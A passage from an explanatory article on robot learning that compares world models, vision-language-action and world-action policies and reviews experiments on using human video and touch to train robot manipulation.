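Longer chunks slow the growth of copying errors but make the robot act for longer without new observations, so designers have to trade one problem against the other.

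### Driving and walking without forecasts

Some robots avoid both problems by using a small, fast policy with no forecast. An early example was DeepDriving, which Chenyi Chen and colleagues at Princeton University published in 2015. Its network estimated 13 quantities from an image, including the car's angle to the road and its distance from the lane markings and the cars ahead, and a simple controller turned these into steering and speed. The researchers called this "direct perception" and contrasted it with identifying everything in the scene before planning a route, and with going straight from an image to a steering angle. The network learned from 12 hours of a person driving in a racing game, and could then drive in the game by itself.

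The 13 quantities resemble affordances because each matters for driving and the network estimates nothing else. But the network estimated them from single images, and Gibson thought theories of vision went wrong by relying on single images. People also had to choose the quantities. The original list left out traffic lights, which a 2018 successor added for driving in a simulated town. Research on driving has since moved mostly towards large networks that also forecast what other road users will do. UniAD, from 2023, tracks the surrounding vehicles, maps the road, forecasts movements and plans a path in a single network.

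Legged robots have done much better without forecasts. In 2020 ETH Zurich and collaborators used reinforcement learning to train a four-legged robot, ANYmal, which walked over mud, snow and rubble without a camera. In simulation they first trained a teacher policy that knew the exact shape and friction of the ground. They then trained a student policy to act like the teacher using only recent readings from the robot's joints and body. A 2022 version that also sensed the terrain finished a mountain hike in about the time the signs suggest for people.

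Rapid Motor Adaptation, from 2021, uses a similar method. As Zhang and Deng describe it, a network compresses recent readings from the robot into a short code that represents conditions such as the robot's load and how slippery the ground is. The code updates 10 times a second, and the walking policy that uses it runs 100 times a second.

These walking robots have short, fast links from sensing to action, which they learned without web data. They are probably the best support that robotics offers for the embodied camp. But they trained in a physics simulator, which is strictly a world model, although people wrote it and the robots did not learn it. *A Step Toward World Models* divides the uses of world models into supporting decisions and helping with training. These robots used the simulator for training and ran without it outdoors.

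A learned world model can replace a simulator in training a robot. In DayDreamer (2022), a Berkeley team had a four-legged robot learn a world model from its own movements and practise inside the model's predictions. The robot learned to stand up and walk in about an hour, with no simulator. It didn't need to plan ahead as it walked, because the practice had already trained its policy.

### Predicting the video first

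Household tasks are harder to simulate than walking, because cloth folds, bags sag and fruit rolls. Some researchers therefore use a video generator in place of a simulator. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes VLAs from world-action models, which start from a video model and learn to predict future observations together with actions.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's DreamZero, the best-known world-action model, which is built from a public video generator with 14 billion parameters. DreamZero takes an instruction, the robot's joint readings, and up to about 6 seconds of past video, and produces the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the 48 actions that should bring it about. The video and the actions both start as random noise, and the network refines them together so that they match. One network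 thus handles both factors in Zhu's formula, the forecast and the inverse dynamics. After the robot moves, real camera images replace the generated ones in the network's memory, so errors in the generated video don't build up.

The team collected about 500 hours of data by steering a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, through varied chores in 22 places such as homes, shops and offices. Recordings averaged 4.4 minutes and about 42 small tasks each. For comparison, the team trained two VLAs on the same data, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Each VLA had two versions, one of which had already been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. All tests used new locations and new objects. The figures are percentages of each task completed, so they give partial credit.

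| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot data | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks like those in training | 62.2 | 27.4 | Near 0 |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5 | 16.3 | Below 1 |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49 | 33 | Not tested |

The new tasks included untying shoelaces, ironing and shaking hands. DreamZero did best at taking a hat off a mannequin, scoring 85.7 per cent. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, and some of these attempts earned partial credit.

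DreamZero's lead is large, but it still completed only 22.5 per cent of the new tasks on the Franka arm. GR00T completed 12.5 per cent and π0.5 completed 7.5 per cent. NVIDIA, which developed DreamZero, ran the tests itself. The training data also suited DreamZero, because the data included few repetitions of each task and VLAs are known to learn best from many. When NVIDIA trained every model on 33 hours of shirt folding and 40 hours of table clearing, the VLAs already trained on robot data did about as well as DreamZero, which kept a clear lead only at packing fruit.

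Xia and Wong (2026), two investors, describe a similar pattern at Physical Intelligence in their essay *具身智能的“大平行理论”会成真吗？*. The company bet that world models would generalize to new tasks much better than VLAs. For a time they did, but the company's own VLAs caught up as it added data. If this pattern is general, a video forecast mainly helps a robot do more with less robot data, which would be a considerable advantage because robot data is expensive.

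Most of DreamZero's failures came from the video it generated, because the robot carried out whatever the video showed, even when it was wrong. A version with 5 billion parameters hallucinated more and scored 21 per cent on simple pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50 per cent for the larger version. Forecasting seems to be the harder part of tasks like these, as people who favour human data expect. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that tasks needing precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key, remain difficult.

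Comparisons in simulation give similar results. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that world-action models often made more progress with the right object than VLAs did and disturbed other objects less. It compared existing models that differ in many respects, so its results don't show that prediction caused the difference.

### Does the robot have to imagine the future while it acts?

Generating video is slow, so several teams have asked whether robots can benefit from predicting video if they do it only during training. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict video but doesn't generate any when it acts. In the paper's tests, this model was competitive with versions that generated future video before acting. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more than skipping video generation when acting. The paper concluded that predicting video probably helps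 mainly by teaching the network a better representation of the world.

In November, *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) challenged this by comparing two policies with the same video network and the same action network. One generated a predicted future and read its actions from it. The other followed Fast-WAM and used only the video network's internal activity for the current view. The table gives their success rates, in per cent, on tasks like those in training and on new ones.

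| Test | Without an imagined future | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar simulated tasks | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| Those tasks with changed objects, positions or instructions | 51.3 | 54.4 |
| New tasks in a different simulator | 9.2 | 96.7 |
| New tasks on a real robot | 13.3 | 80.0 |

The models in the top two rows learned a standard set of simulated tasks, and those in the bottom two learned from a large, varied collection of real robot recordings. The policy without future prediction did almost as well on the familiar tasks, which may explain why *Fast-WAM* found little difference. On the real robot, this policy put at least one of three blocks in a bowl in 80 per cent of runs but never all three. It also handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

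Kapoor and colleagues think that the policy needs information about which possible future it is heading for, but not a detailed picture of that future. A person can pick up a mug by its handle or its rim, but a hand that aims for the average of the two will miss both. Their system, iWAM, relies on the fact that this type of video generator turns random noise into a picture by a reversible process, so each possible future corresponds to one pattern of noise. In training, the system works back from the real future to its noise, and the network learns to go from that noise to the future in a single step. The policy learns to act from the network's internal activity during that step. When the robot acts, the system picks random noise and runs the step once, without producing a picture. iWAM came close to the success rate of the policy that generates a future, with about a sixth of the delay.

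This is the strongest evidence so far that computing something about the future at run time helps a robot with new tasks. But the real-robot results come from 60 runs per policy, and Kapoor and colleagues trained their own version of Fast-WAM's approach. A policy that never gets a cube into a bowl in 20 simulated attempts has learned little that it can use outside its training scenes, so the result may reflect this particular way of leaving out computation about the future more than it reflects policies that never had a video model.

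A world model can also choose among a policy's suggestions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA proposed eight possible movements, and a world model chose the one whose predicted result came closest to a subgoal. Success on 16 tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent, and no task got worse. On variants of familiar objects, success rose from 25 to 49 per cent. On tasks with new objects or movements, it stayed near zero because none of the eight suggestions was any good.

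Other teams use a world model only in training, as the builders of the walking robots did. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) trains a small policy so that its internal features resemble those of a world model. The gains were modest but consistent, and the policy ran as fast as before. *WorldSample* (2026) combines practice on a real robot with examples that a world model generates. It averaged 82 per cent success across five tasks, compared with 56 per cent for HIL-SERL, an established method in which the robot practises only in the real world and a person steps in when necessary.

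*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) distinguishes four ways of adding a world model to a VLA. They range from using predictions only as an extra training signal to having a separate predictor give the policy pictures of subgoals to aim for. According to the paper, the field lacked a systematic, controlled comparison of the four, so it was unclear how the choice between them affects the benefit of a world model.

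### Faster reactions

Better forecasts don't help a robot that can't respond when a forecast turns out to be wrong. *πR²* (Park and Tulsiani, 2026) improves a VLA's reactions without adding a world model. It starts from GR00T N1.7, which needs about 60 milliseconds to process images and language and another 80 to generate a chunk of actions. Readings from the joints and fingertips take almost no time to process, so πR² separates them from the images. Vision and language run in the background, and the action generator uses the latest result available while getting fresh joint and force readings every 40 milliseconds.

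To maintain that rate, πR² keeps a queue of future actions instead of generating each chunk from scratch. The next action in the queue is almost finished, while later ones are still mostly noise. Each update refines the whole queue by one step and releases the action at the front, so the newest readings influence each action just before the robot carries it out.

The researchers tested this on an arm with a dexterous hand. In one task, the robot had to catch a falling book. All four methods started from the same VLA and trained on the same demonstrations. The figures are the number of successes in 20 attempts.

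| Task | Stops to compute each chunk | Computes while moving, averages overlapping chunks | Computes while moving, plans around actions already under way | πR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a ball in a bowl and move the bowl | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Pull a book from a pile and put it away | 4 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Stand a box up and slot it between books | 11 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Catch a falling book | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

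When pulling the book from the pile, πR² gripped with about 50 newtons and stopped. The strongest competitor kept following its earlier plan after its fingers touched the book, squeezed with about 120 newtons and dropped it.

In the example of the fragile cup, the fingers must change their pressure as soon as the cup slips. People's grip reflexes take about 75 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng, and πR² uses touch readings at most a few hundredths of a second old. So a model that began with web data can learn to link touch directly to action, without a general description of the scene in between. πR² needed 100 to 300 demonstrations of each task to learn this, all on a robot that could sense forces. It still reacts slowly to what it sees, because new images must first pass through the general description.

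*OMNITACTUNE* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds touch to an existing visual policy without changing that policy. A small network adjusts each of the policy's actions according to readings from a touch sensor in the gripper, and it learns to do this by reinforcement learning on the real robot. The tasks were putting a peg in a hole, plugging in a charger, and opening a cap and a box. The visual policies alone succeeded in 5 to 40 per cent of attempts. After 40 to 80 minutes of practice, the corrected policies succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent. An earlier correction method that used only vision averaged 37.5 per cent on the same tasks, compared with about 94 per cent for *OMNITACTUNE*.

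Some tasks hardly need a large model. *MobileNeTTT* (Boretti, Bich and colleagues, 2026) steers a wheeled robot by time to transit, a close relative of tau. This is the time until the robot draws level with something it will pass, such as a point on a wall. If the robot drives straight at a steady speed, the point's image moves away from the centre of the view. The time to transit is the image's distance from the centre divided by the rate at which that distance grows. As with tau, the robot doesn't need to know how far away the point is or how fast it is moving itself. To stay in the middle of a corridor, it turns towards the side where the times are longer.

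An earlier version measured these times from optic flow and often failed. Turning the camera distorts the flow, so the robot had to drive straight to measure and then turn without measuring. Blank walls gave it nothing to track. The new version uses a network with 1.95 million parameters, more than a thousand times fewer than a typical VLA. It estimates distance for each cell of a coarse 10-by-20 grid over the image and divides by the robot's known speed. It processes 97 frames a second on a small onboard computer. With the same steering rule, the two versions got through these courses without hitting anything:

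| Course | From optic flow | From estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| L-shaped corridor (simulated) | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Obstacle course (simulated) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| People walking about (simulated) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Obstacle course (real) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The steering rule could support Gibson's view, because it works without a map or a forecast. The robot's perception is closer to Helmholtz's account, because the network infers distance from learned regularities and the robot has to know its own speed. It still fits the weak reading of direct perception, since the robot works out only a rough version of what the rule needs. But the rule only keeps the robot clear of walls and obstacles, and the robot can't take instructions.

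### When is a prediction worth the wait?

The world keeps changing while a robot computes. The table shows how far the belt, which moves at 0.3 metres per second, travels while each system computes once. It leaves out the time the robot then spends carrying out the chunk.

| System | Computing time | Movement of the belt |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNeTTT | 10 ms | 0.3 cm |
| Typical VLAs | 60–200 ms | 2–6 cm |
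| DreamZero after optimization | 150 ms | 4.5 cm |
| Fast-WAM | 190 ms | 6 cm |
| World-action models that imagine first | 0.3–1.2 s | 9–36 cm |
| DreamZero on one processor, before optimization | 5.7 s | 1.7 m |
| V-JEPA 2 planning an arm movement | 16 s | 4.8 m |

The figures for VLAs, Fast-WAM and world-action models in general come from Zhang and Deng. DreamZero became 38 times faster through changes that included newer hardware, splitting the work between two processors and refining the actions in fewer steps. It now runs about 7 times a second on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre chips, while some VLAs run more than 20 times a second on consumer hardware. Its robot also keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk of actions, as robots with VLAs often do.

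Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World models*, propose judging a world model by how much its predictions improve a robot's actions for each unit of computing, rather than by how realistic its video looks. A robot has limited time, computing power and data, so the model's usefulness also depends on what it computes, how far ahead it predicts and where the calculation runs. They call this problem the "computational usability gap".

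Whether robots act better with a world model depends on the task, as DreamZero's speed-ups show. With four refinement steps, DreamZero took 350 milliseconds to compute its actions and completed 83 per cent of a table-clearing task. With one step, it took 150 milliseconds and completed 52 per cent, or 74 per cent after extra training for single-step use. Dishes stay where they are, so the extra 200 milliseconds do no harm, but on the belt they would add 6 centimetres to the error. A robot could reasonably predict what will happen before it chooses which dish to pick up, and stop predicting once its fingers touch the dish.

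Zhang and Deng recommend letting a robot consult a slow predictor as a tool, for example to check whether a planned grip is firm enough before lifting an object. They would put a predictor in the control loop only if it predicts the outcome before the sensor readings arrive. They take this idea from the cerebellum, which many neuroscientists believe predicts the results of the body's movements within tens of milliseconds.

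In the same November survey, Zhang and Deng also propose giving robots a second visual system. The brain has one visual pathway that mainly recognizes things and another that guides movement, whereas most robot policies use a single encoder designed for recognition. Zhang and Deng would keep that encoder for working out what is in the scene and add a fast one that runs at the camera's full rate. For each frame, the fast encoder would pass a few numbers about motion, including optic flow, time to contact, and how quickly the hand is approaching a surface, straight to the part of the policy that controls the robot.

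That list fits Gibson and Lee's ideas, but the proposed training also draws on other approaches. The fast encoder would first learn from large video models, which already represent much about how things move. It would then train together with the policy to predict actions and the quantities on the list. Zhang and Deng offer the design as a hypothesis. A good test would be catching a toy in flight, their example of something a child can do while a robot is still working out where the toy is.

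## Which parts of human data help robots?

Zhang and Deng would train their fast encoder using large video models. These models learned from video that people made, in which the hands are nearly always human. A robot that starts from such a model has some knowledge of how cups, cloths and doors move, but its body is unlike any in the video. Researchers call the difference between the body that produced the data and the body that must act on it the embodiment gap.

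People and robots can do the same task very differently. In *EGOWAM*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) recorded people and a two-armed robot putting a cup on a saucer. The people tended to hold the cup from the side, while the robot's gripper took it from the front. The people turned their heads, while the robot's camera stayed still. The people were also quicker, getting about as far in one second as a person steering the robot did in one and a half.

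Researchers can use the gap to test the last two steps of the argument from embodiment. It holds that models trained on human data represent the world in human terms, lack direct links from sensing to acting, and so make worse robots. If so, adding recordings of people to a robot's training should help very little, or only with things like the names of objects. Researchers can add human data in several forms and measure how much each one helps.

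### Ways to learn from somebody else's hands

One way to use human data is to train only the part of the network that processes images. R3M, from 2022, learned from Ego4D, a collection of about 3,000 hours of egocentric video, which is recorded from the wearer's viewpoint, usually by a head-mounted camera. The network learned to represent frames close together in time as similar, and to match clips with descriptions of them. Robots then used these representations unchanged to learn tasks from fewer demonstrations.

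A model can also learn to predict what comes next in a video, as V-JEPA 2 and DreamZero do. Or software can estimate the position of the person's hands in each frame and convert their path into gripper movements, which serve as rough substitutes for the missing action labels. Other researchers use video to train a network to score how far along a task is. In a clip of somebody washing up, for example, later frames usually show a cleaner plate. The score can then serve as a reward while a robot practises. ReWiND, one such system, plays clips backwards so that the network also sees examples of progress being lost.

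Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* and conclude that each one replaces one problem with another. A progress score doesn't show a robot which actions will make progress, and a robot may be unable to carry out a human strategy. Most recent work therefore uses joint training, in which one network learns from recordings of both people and robots.

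### Does a better vision-language model make a better robot?

The web-trained part of a VLA is the easiest to test, because engineers can swap it for another. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine vision-language models into robot policies in the same way, adding less than 1 per cent new parameters to each. Every policy received one camera image and an instruction, but no joint readings. The researchers trained and tested the policies on three simulated benchmarks. The Calvin score is the number of tasks a robot completes in a row, out of five, and the SimplerEnv and Libero scores are success rates in per cent. The table shows four of the nine models.

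| Model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

On Calvin, models that answered questions about pictures better also controlled robots better. There was no apparent relationship on SimplerEnv or Libero. Kosmos-2, a small, old model, came last of the nine on Calvin, first on SimplerEnv and second on Libero.

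Kosmos-2's lead on SimplerEnv comes entirely from stacking cubes, where it succeeded in 29 per cent of attempts and most of the other models never succeeded. Qwen3-VL 8B did better on average over the other three tasks. Each SimplerEnv score is based on only 96 attempts. The more secure finding is that a model with fifteen times the parameters gave no reliable advantage.

Zhang and colleagues then trained some of the models further on tasks that seem useful for a robot, such as pointing at a named spot, judging distances, and answering questions about recordings of robots. The models improved at these tasks, and one got about 60 per cent better at the questions about robot recordings. But none of the seven kinds of extra training produced a better policy on Calvin, and most produced a slightly worse one. *PhysBrain* (2025), by contrast, reports higher success rates for robots built on a vision-language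 model that learned from about three million structured examples drawn from egocentric video of people. Perhaps the viewpoint made the difference, since a robot also sees from its own body, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

The clearest result in *VLM4VLA* is that performance drops sharply when the vision encoder isn't trained on robot data. When Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder after web training and trained everything else on robot data, success on SimplerEnv fell from 48 to 24 per cent for one model and from 55 to 13 per cent for another. Freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference. They conclude that vision is the bottleneck and language isn't, which slightly overstates the result, because word embeddings are only the language model's input layer and the team didn't try freezing the rest.

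Simulated images look different from photographs, so the encoder might only have needed to adapt to them. To check, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model to predict a robot's actions from real photographs, then built a policy on it with the encoder frozen. The policy succeeded 46 per cent of the time if the encoder had been updated during pretraining, and 28 per cent if it had not, the same as with no pretraining at all. So the encoder lacked some information about action, and exposure to real images wasn't enough to provide it.

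This supports the third step of the argument from embodiment, at least for these models. A network needs different things to describe a picture than to reach into the scene. But policies that started with no web training performed very badly on two of the three benchmarks. Web training was necessary, and the encoder could learn the rest from robot data.

### Sorting eggs by colour

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), the American company Physical Intelligence tested what people's recorded movements add by treating a person as one more type of robot. People wore a camera on the head, and sometimes one on each wrist, while doing chores. Software tracked the head camera and 17 points on each hand. The team treated the palm, middle finger and ring finger as a gripper and recorded its movement.

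They collected only 14 hours of human recordings and mixed them half and half with robot data for the most similar task the robot already knew. In each case, the human recordings showed something that the robot data didn't. The figures are percentages and measure success for the first two tasks, objects put in the right place for the third, and eggs sorted correctly for the fourth.

| Task | What only the people showed | Robot data alone | With human data |
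|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | A new home | 32 | 71 |
| Tidy a dresser | A new home | 25 | 50 |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53 | 63 |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57 | 78 |

The robot could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton. Without the human recordings, it placed eggs more or less at random. It learned to sort them by colour from recordings of people, whose hands differ from its own.

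Human data helped more when the model had already trained on more varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had trained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the variety in the company's data from that type of robot, and with one that had also trained on other types. The models with none or a quarter gained nothing from the human data, those with three quarters or more gained a great deal, and the one that had also trained on other types gained most. Human and robot recordings produced quite separate patterns of internal activity in the models with little robot experience, but the patterns overlapped in models with more.

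Both sides can cite these results. A model trained only on web data couldn't learn from the human recordings at all, which is roughly what the embodied camp would predict. It first needed varied experience of acting, much as Pezzulo and colleagues say a child does. After that, a few hours of human recordings helped nearly as much as recordings of the same task on the robot itself for the egg and dresser tasks. For clearing the table, the robot's own data was clearly better, and human recordings helped about as much as seven and a half hours of data from a different model of robot arm.

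The team left grip out of the human data and let the model learn it from robots, because cameras can't easily show how far a hand has closed around an object. The recordings of people were also very different from web video, since the people repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view of the camera.

### What should the robot learn to predict?

Copying hand movements works badly when a person's way of doing a task doesn't suit the robot. If the policy learns that cups are held from the side, the robot will attempt that grip and fail. Li and colleagues built EgoWAM to see whether human data could help in another way. Its network has one output that produces actions and another that predicts how the scene will look or move a second or so later. The two outputs share a core, so recordings of people can improve the core through the prediction even where their actions are no use. The team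 removes the prediction output after training, and the policy runs 30 times a second.

They then asked what the network should predict, and proposed three requirements for a good target:

- It should leave out appearance, so that the network doesn't spend effort on the look of a sleeve or a gripper.
- It should describe the effect and ignore who caused it, so that a hand and a gripper that move a cup the same way give the same target.
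- It should separate movement of the camera from movement in the scene.

Head movement matters more than it may seem. The people's heads turned by about 4.7 degrees over the second that the network had to predict, which makes a saucer 60 centimetres away appear to slide 5 centimetres along the table.

Li and colleagues compared three targets. One was the future image itself, in the compressed form that video generators use. Another was the future image as described by DINO, a network that learned from images without labels and turns each patch into a list of numbers that depends more on what is there than on its exact colours. The last was 3D flow. A tracker follows 1,120 points and works out where each one goes in three dimensions. If $X_t$ is a point's position at the start and $\tilde X_{t+T}$ is its position $T$ seconds later, both measured from where the camera was at the start, the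 target is

$$F = \tilde X_{t+T} - X_t$$

$F$ is zero for the saucer, however much the head turns. For a cup moved 20 centimetres, $F$ is 20 centimetres whether a hand or a gripper moved it.

| Target | Leaves out appearance | Ignores who acted | Separates camera movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | No | No |
| DINO features | Yes | Largely | Partly |
| 3D flow | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The robot had three tasks: turn a cup upright, pass it from one arm to the other and put it on a saucer; fold a T-shirt in three steps; and open a grocery bag and load three items in order. For each task, the team had about three hours of robot data, two hours of data from people working in the same scene, and 7 to 21 hours from people in many different places, taken from a collection called EgoVerse. They ran 1,800 trials on the real robot, half with familiar objects in a familiar scene and half with new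 objects or new scenes.

Adding human data made the policy that only copied actions worse at the cup and T-shirt tasks. It improved only on the grocery task, where people and robots pick things up similarly. The policies that predicted DINO features or 3D flow improved consistently, and more so with the larger, more varied dataset. Predicting pixels helped much less. On the cup task with familiar objects, the two pixel-based policies succeeded 45 to 50 per cent of the time after training with EgoVerse, while the DINO and 3D flow policies succeeded 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

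Of the targets tested, DINO features transferred best to new objects and scenes, with up to fourfold gains, and 3D flow did best in familiar ones, with gains of 20 to 30 per cent. Li and colleagues report the highest overall scores for 3D flow. These results call for some caution, because a fourfold gain must start from a success rate of 25 per cent or less. Each score in an individual test also comes from 20 trials, so a success rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. In one comparison on the cup task in new scenes, a policy that learned from people only through 3D flow succeeded in one of ten trials, and a policy that learned only through their actions succeeded in none.

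Other checks make the main result more convincing. The part of the network that made predictions was smallest for 3D flow, at 9 million parameters, and largest for the network that started from a pretrained video generator, at about 1.4 billion, so size doesn't explain the ranking. When people loaded groceries in a deliberately awkward way, the policy that copied actions collapsed, but the 3D flow policy still beat one trained on robot data alone. When a person put the cup down the way the robot does, keeping their head still, copying actions worked too, and the policies that predicted pixels or DINO features improved.

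When further trained only on the robot's recordings of the grocery task, the pretrained video generator also predicted that the bag was open before the gripper had touched it. Li and colleagues attributed this to the pictures it had learned from, in which bags are usually open. The policy then skipped opening the bag and reached for the groceries. Adding first-person video of people opening bags corrected the error, so one kind of human data removed a false cue that the model had learned from another.

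None of these experiments taught a robot a new movement. Li and colleagues say that a robot that has only folded T-shirts cannot yet learn to fold shorts from people. Similarly, the egg-sorting robot learned a new rule for movements it could already make. The robots used human data mostly to learn where to act and what should happen there, and they learned how to move from robot data.

### Drawing the motion

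*FlowWAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses optic flow, which software can extract from any video, to stand in for actions. It represents the flow as a coloured picture, in which the hue at each point shows the direction of movement and the strength of the colour shows its speed. A video generator learns to produce a video of the scene alongside one of the coloured flow, and a smaller network turns the generator's internal activity into commands for the robot. The generator can therefore train on videos of people that have no action labels.

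FlowWAM's tests used RoboTwin, a simulator with 50 tasks for two arms. Training on egocentric video of people raised average success from 82.4 to 92.9 per cent in tidy scenes and from 80.8 to 92.1 per cent in scenes with changed lighting, clutter and positions. These gains of 10.5 and 11.3 points are similar, though Chen, Li and their colleagues describe the second as clearly larger. Flow did not put FlowWAM far ahead of its rivals in simulation, since Fast-WAM scored about 92 per cent in both kinds of scene. The lead was wider on real robots, where FlowWAM succeeded in 53 of 70 attempts at seven tasks, against 43 for π0.5 and 40 for another world-action model.

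Chen, Li and their colleagues also gave the model the same flow as plain numbers instead of colours, and success fell from 89.8 to 72.3 per cent. Both versions contained the same information, so much of the benefit of flow came from putting motion in a form that a network trained on ordinary video could already handle.

*AnyWorld* (Chen, Bai et al., 2026) addresses the embodiment gap more literally, by redrawing the person as a robot. Its model takes a clip of a person working and separates the hand movements, the camera path and the body performing the action. It can then generate a clip of a robot making the same movement, in the same room or a different one. Another step converts the path of the person's wrist into actions the robot can carry out. The method does not need paired footage of a person and a robot doing the same thing.

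The team added these clips to the training of a policy that had already learned from the original human video. On 18 simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 49.8 to 54.6 per cent. On IRON, a real humanoid robot, successes at picking up a banana against changing backgrounds rose from 4 to 11 in 20 tries.

Two smaller experiments show more clearly which part of the data helped. IRON could put an object in a container, but if one object was already inside and another was still on the table, it hardly moved, as though the task were finished. Training on redrawn clips of people in that situation got it moving again. IRON also couldn't follow an instruction to take the left or right object, because its training had never included such a choice. Pairing the matching left and right movements with its old one-sided pictures didn't reliably fix this. It learned to choose only when it also saw pictures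 of itself facing two objects. Chen, Bai and their colleagues give no success rates for these experiments, but the comparison is sensible, because a movement is of little use to a robot that can't tell from what it sees when to make it.

### Is this what Gibson described?

Some of this evidence fits Gibson's account of direct perception. Gibson thought that the useful information in light lies in relations that stay the same when the illumination changes, and prediction targets that ignore appearance transferred better than pixels. He also held that a moving observer can tell her own movement from what stays still in the world, which is close to the requirement that a target should separate the camera's movement from the scene's. When they ran, the EgoWAM policies were direct in the weak sense that they went from image to action, 30 times a second, without making a forecast. If human video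 can improve that link between image and action, the embodied camp is wrong to suppose that such data leads only to general descriptions.

The resemblance is only partial, however. 3D flow is measured in metres and comes from a network that estimates depth from images, which is the kind of inference Gibson rejected. EgoWAM also discards the observer's own movement, whereas Gibson thought animals use it. A pilot can see where she is heading from Gibson's optic flow, but not from a target that is zero for everything stationary. This doesn't matter for a robot whose head is fixed in place, but a walking robot would lose useful information about its heading.

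The sharpest difference is over the role of the body. An affordance depends on who is acting, so a credit card on a table allows different actions for a hand and a gripper. Li and colleagues want a target that is the same for both. In their experiments, the information that transferred from humans to the robot was therefore about the part of the scene that isn't an affordance, and the robot had to learn from its own data which grips its body could manage.

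DINO features fit Gibson's theory worst of all. They come from still images and represent roughly what kind of thing is where, which he thought an animal could do without. Yet they helped most with new objects and new scenes. A robot handling an unfamiliar mug apparently gains from a network trained on images of thousands of mugs, but knowing how things move helps it more when it must set the mug down in the right spot. This division is close to the two visual systems that Zhang and Deng propose.

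### Hands that can't feel

Rodney Brooks, whose robots of the 1980s worked without maps, doubts that video of people will teach robots to use their hands. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) argues that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous, however many billions of dollars investors spend on training them. *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst* (Loizos, 2025) reports that he is particularly critical of companies such as Tesla and Figure that show robots videos of people doing tasks. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video captures nothing they register. Scientific American quotes his forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called this "a few-years-away problem".

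Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly advised in June 2026 that the open problems lie at the sensorimotor level. Work on those problems can still use video of people. A 2025 paper he co-wrote predicts egocentric video from the movements of the wearer's whole body, pairing what a person sees with what she does.

Brooks is right that video leaves out touch and force, and the researchers who use it mostly agree. Kareer and colleagues used only robot data to learn grip, and AnyWorld lists touch and contact forces among the things its clips can't capture. Precision is also a problem. In a simulated version of EgoWAM's experiment, every policy failed almost every time to hang a mug on a thin rack. But that version used only robot data, so human hand data can't have caused the failure.

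Brooks's argument is strongest against anyone who expects robots to learn dexterity from video alone, which none of the successful systems here did. Robots can also acquire touch late. OMNITACTUNE started with a vision-only policy and learned to plug in a charger with under an hour and a half of practice. This has not yet been shown to work for a many-fingered hand doing many different jobs, which is the subject of Brooks's forecast, and most of the forecast's ten years are still to come.

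Those who want to scale up human video reply that it becomes more useful as models get larger. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) compares the egg-sorting result with abilities that appear in language models only above a certain size. If that is right, early failures to learn from people are weak evidence of what larger models will do. But the published evidence covers four tasks and one company's robots, and the gain from human video rose with the variety of robot data, which is more expensive to collect.

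The two sides debated at a workshop of Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading robotics conference, in July 2026. Zhang Lu (2026) reported the debate for the Chinese technology site Leiphone in *顶会具身辩论赛实况*. One question was whether world models should learn mainly from internet and human video or mainly from robots. Li Chen of OpenDriveLab and Laura Smith of Physical Intelligence argued for robots, because robot data records real forces and the results of real actions. Chen thought internet video could at best suggest intermediate goals, and that grasping and fine control had to come from the robot's own experience. Danfei Xu, a co-author of both EgoWAM and the egg-sorting study, answered that robot data is too scarce to cover the unusual situations a robot will meet. Sherry Yang of Google and New York University suggested treating people as another kind of robot. The panel largely agreed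 that both sources are indispensable, and the audience of about a hundred researchers voted 61 to 39 per cent for internet and human video.

In an earlier vote that day, though, the audience preferred actions to generated video as the basis for a controllable world model. Yang said she had once favoured pixels, but had found even very large models unreliable when a task involved delicate contact. Xu, although on the winning side of the debate about video, made the fair point that people feeling for something in the dark don't need to picture it, because they go by touch and force.

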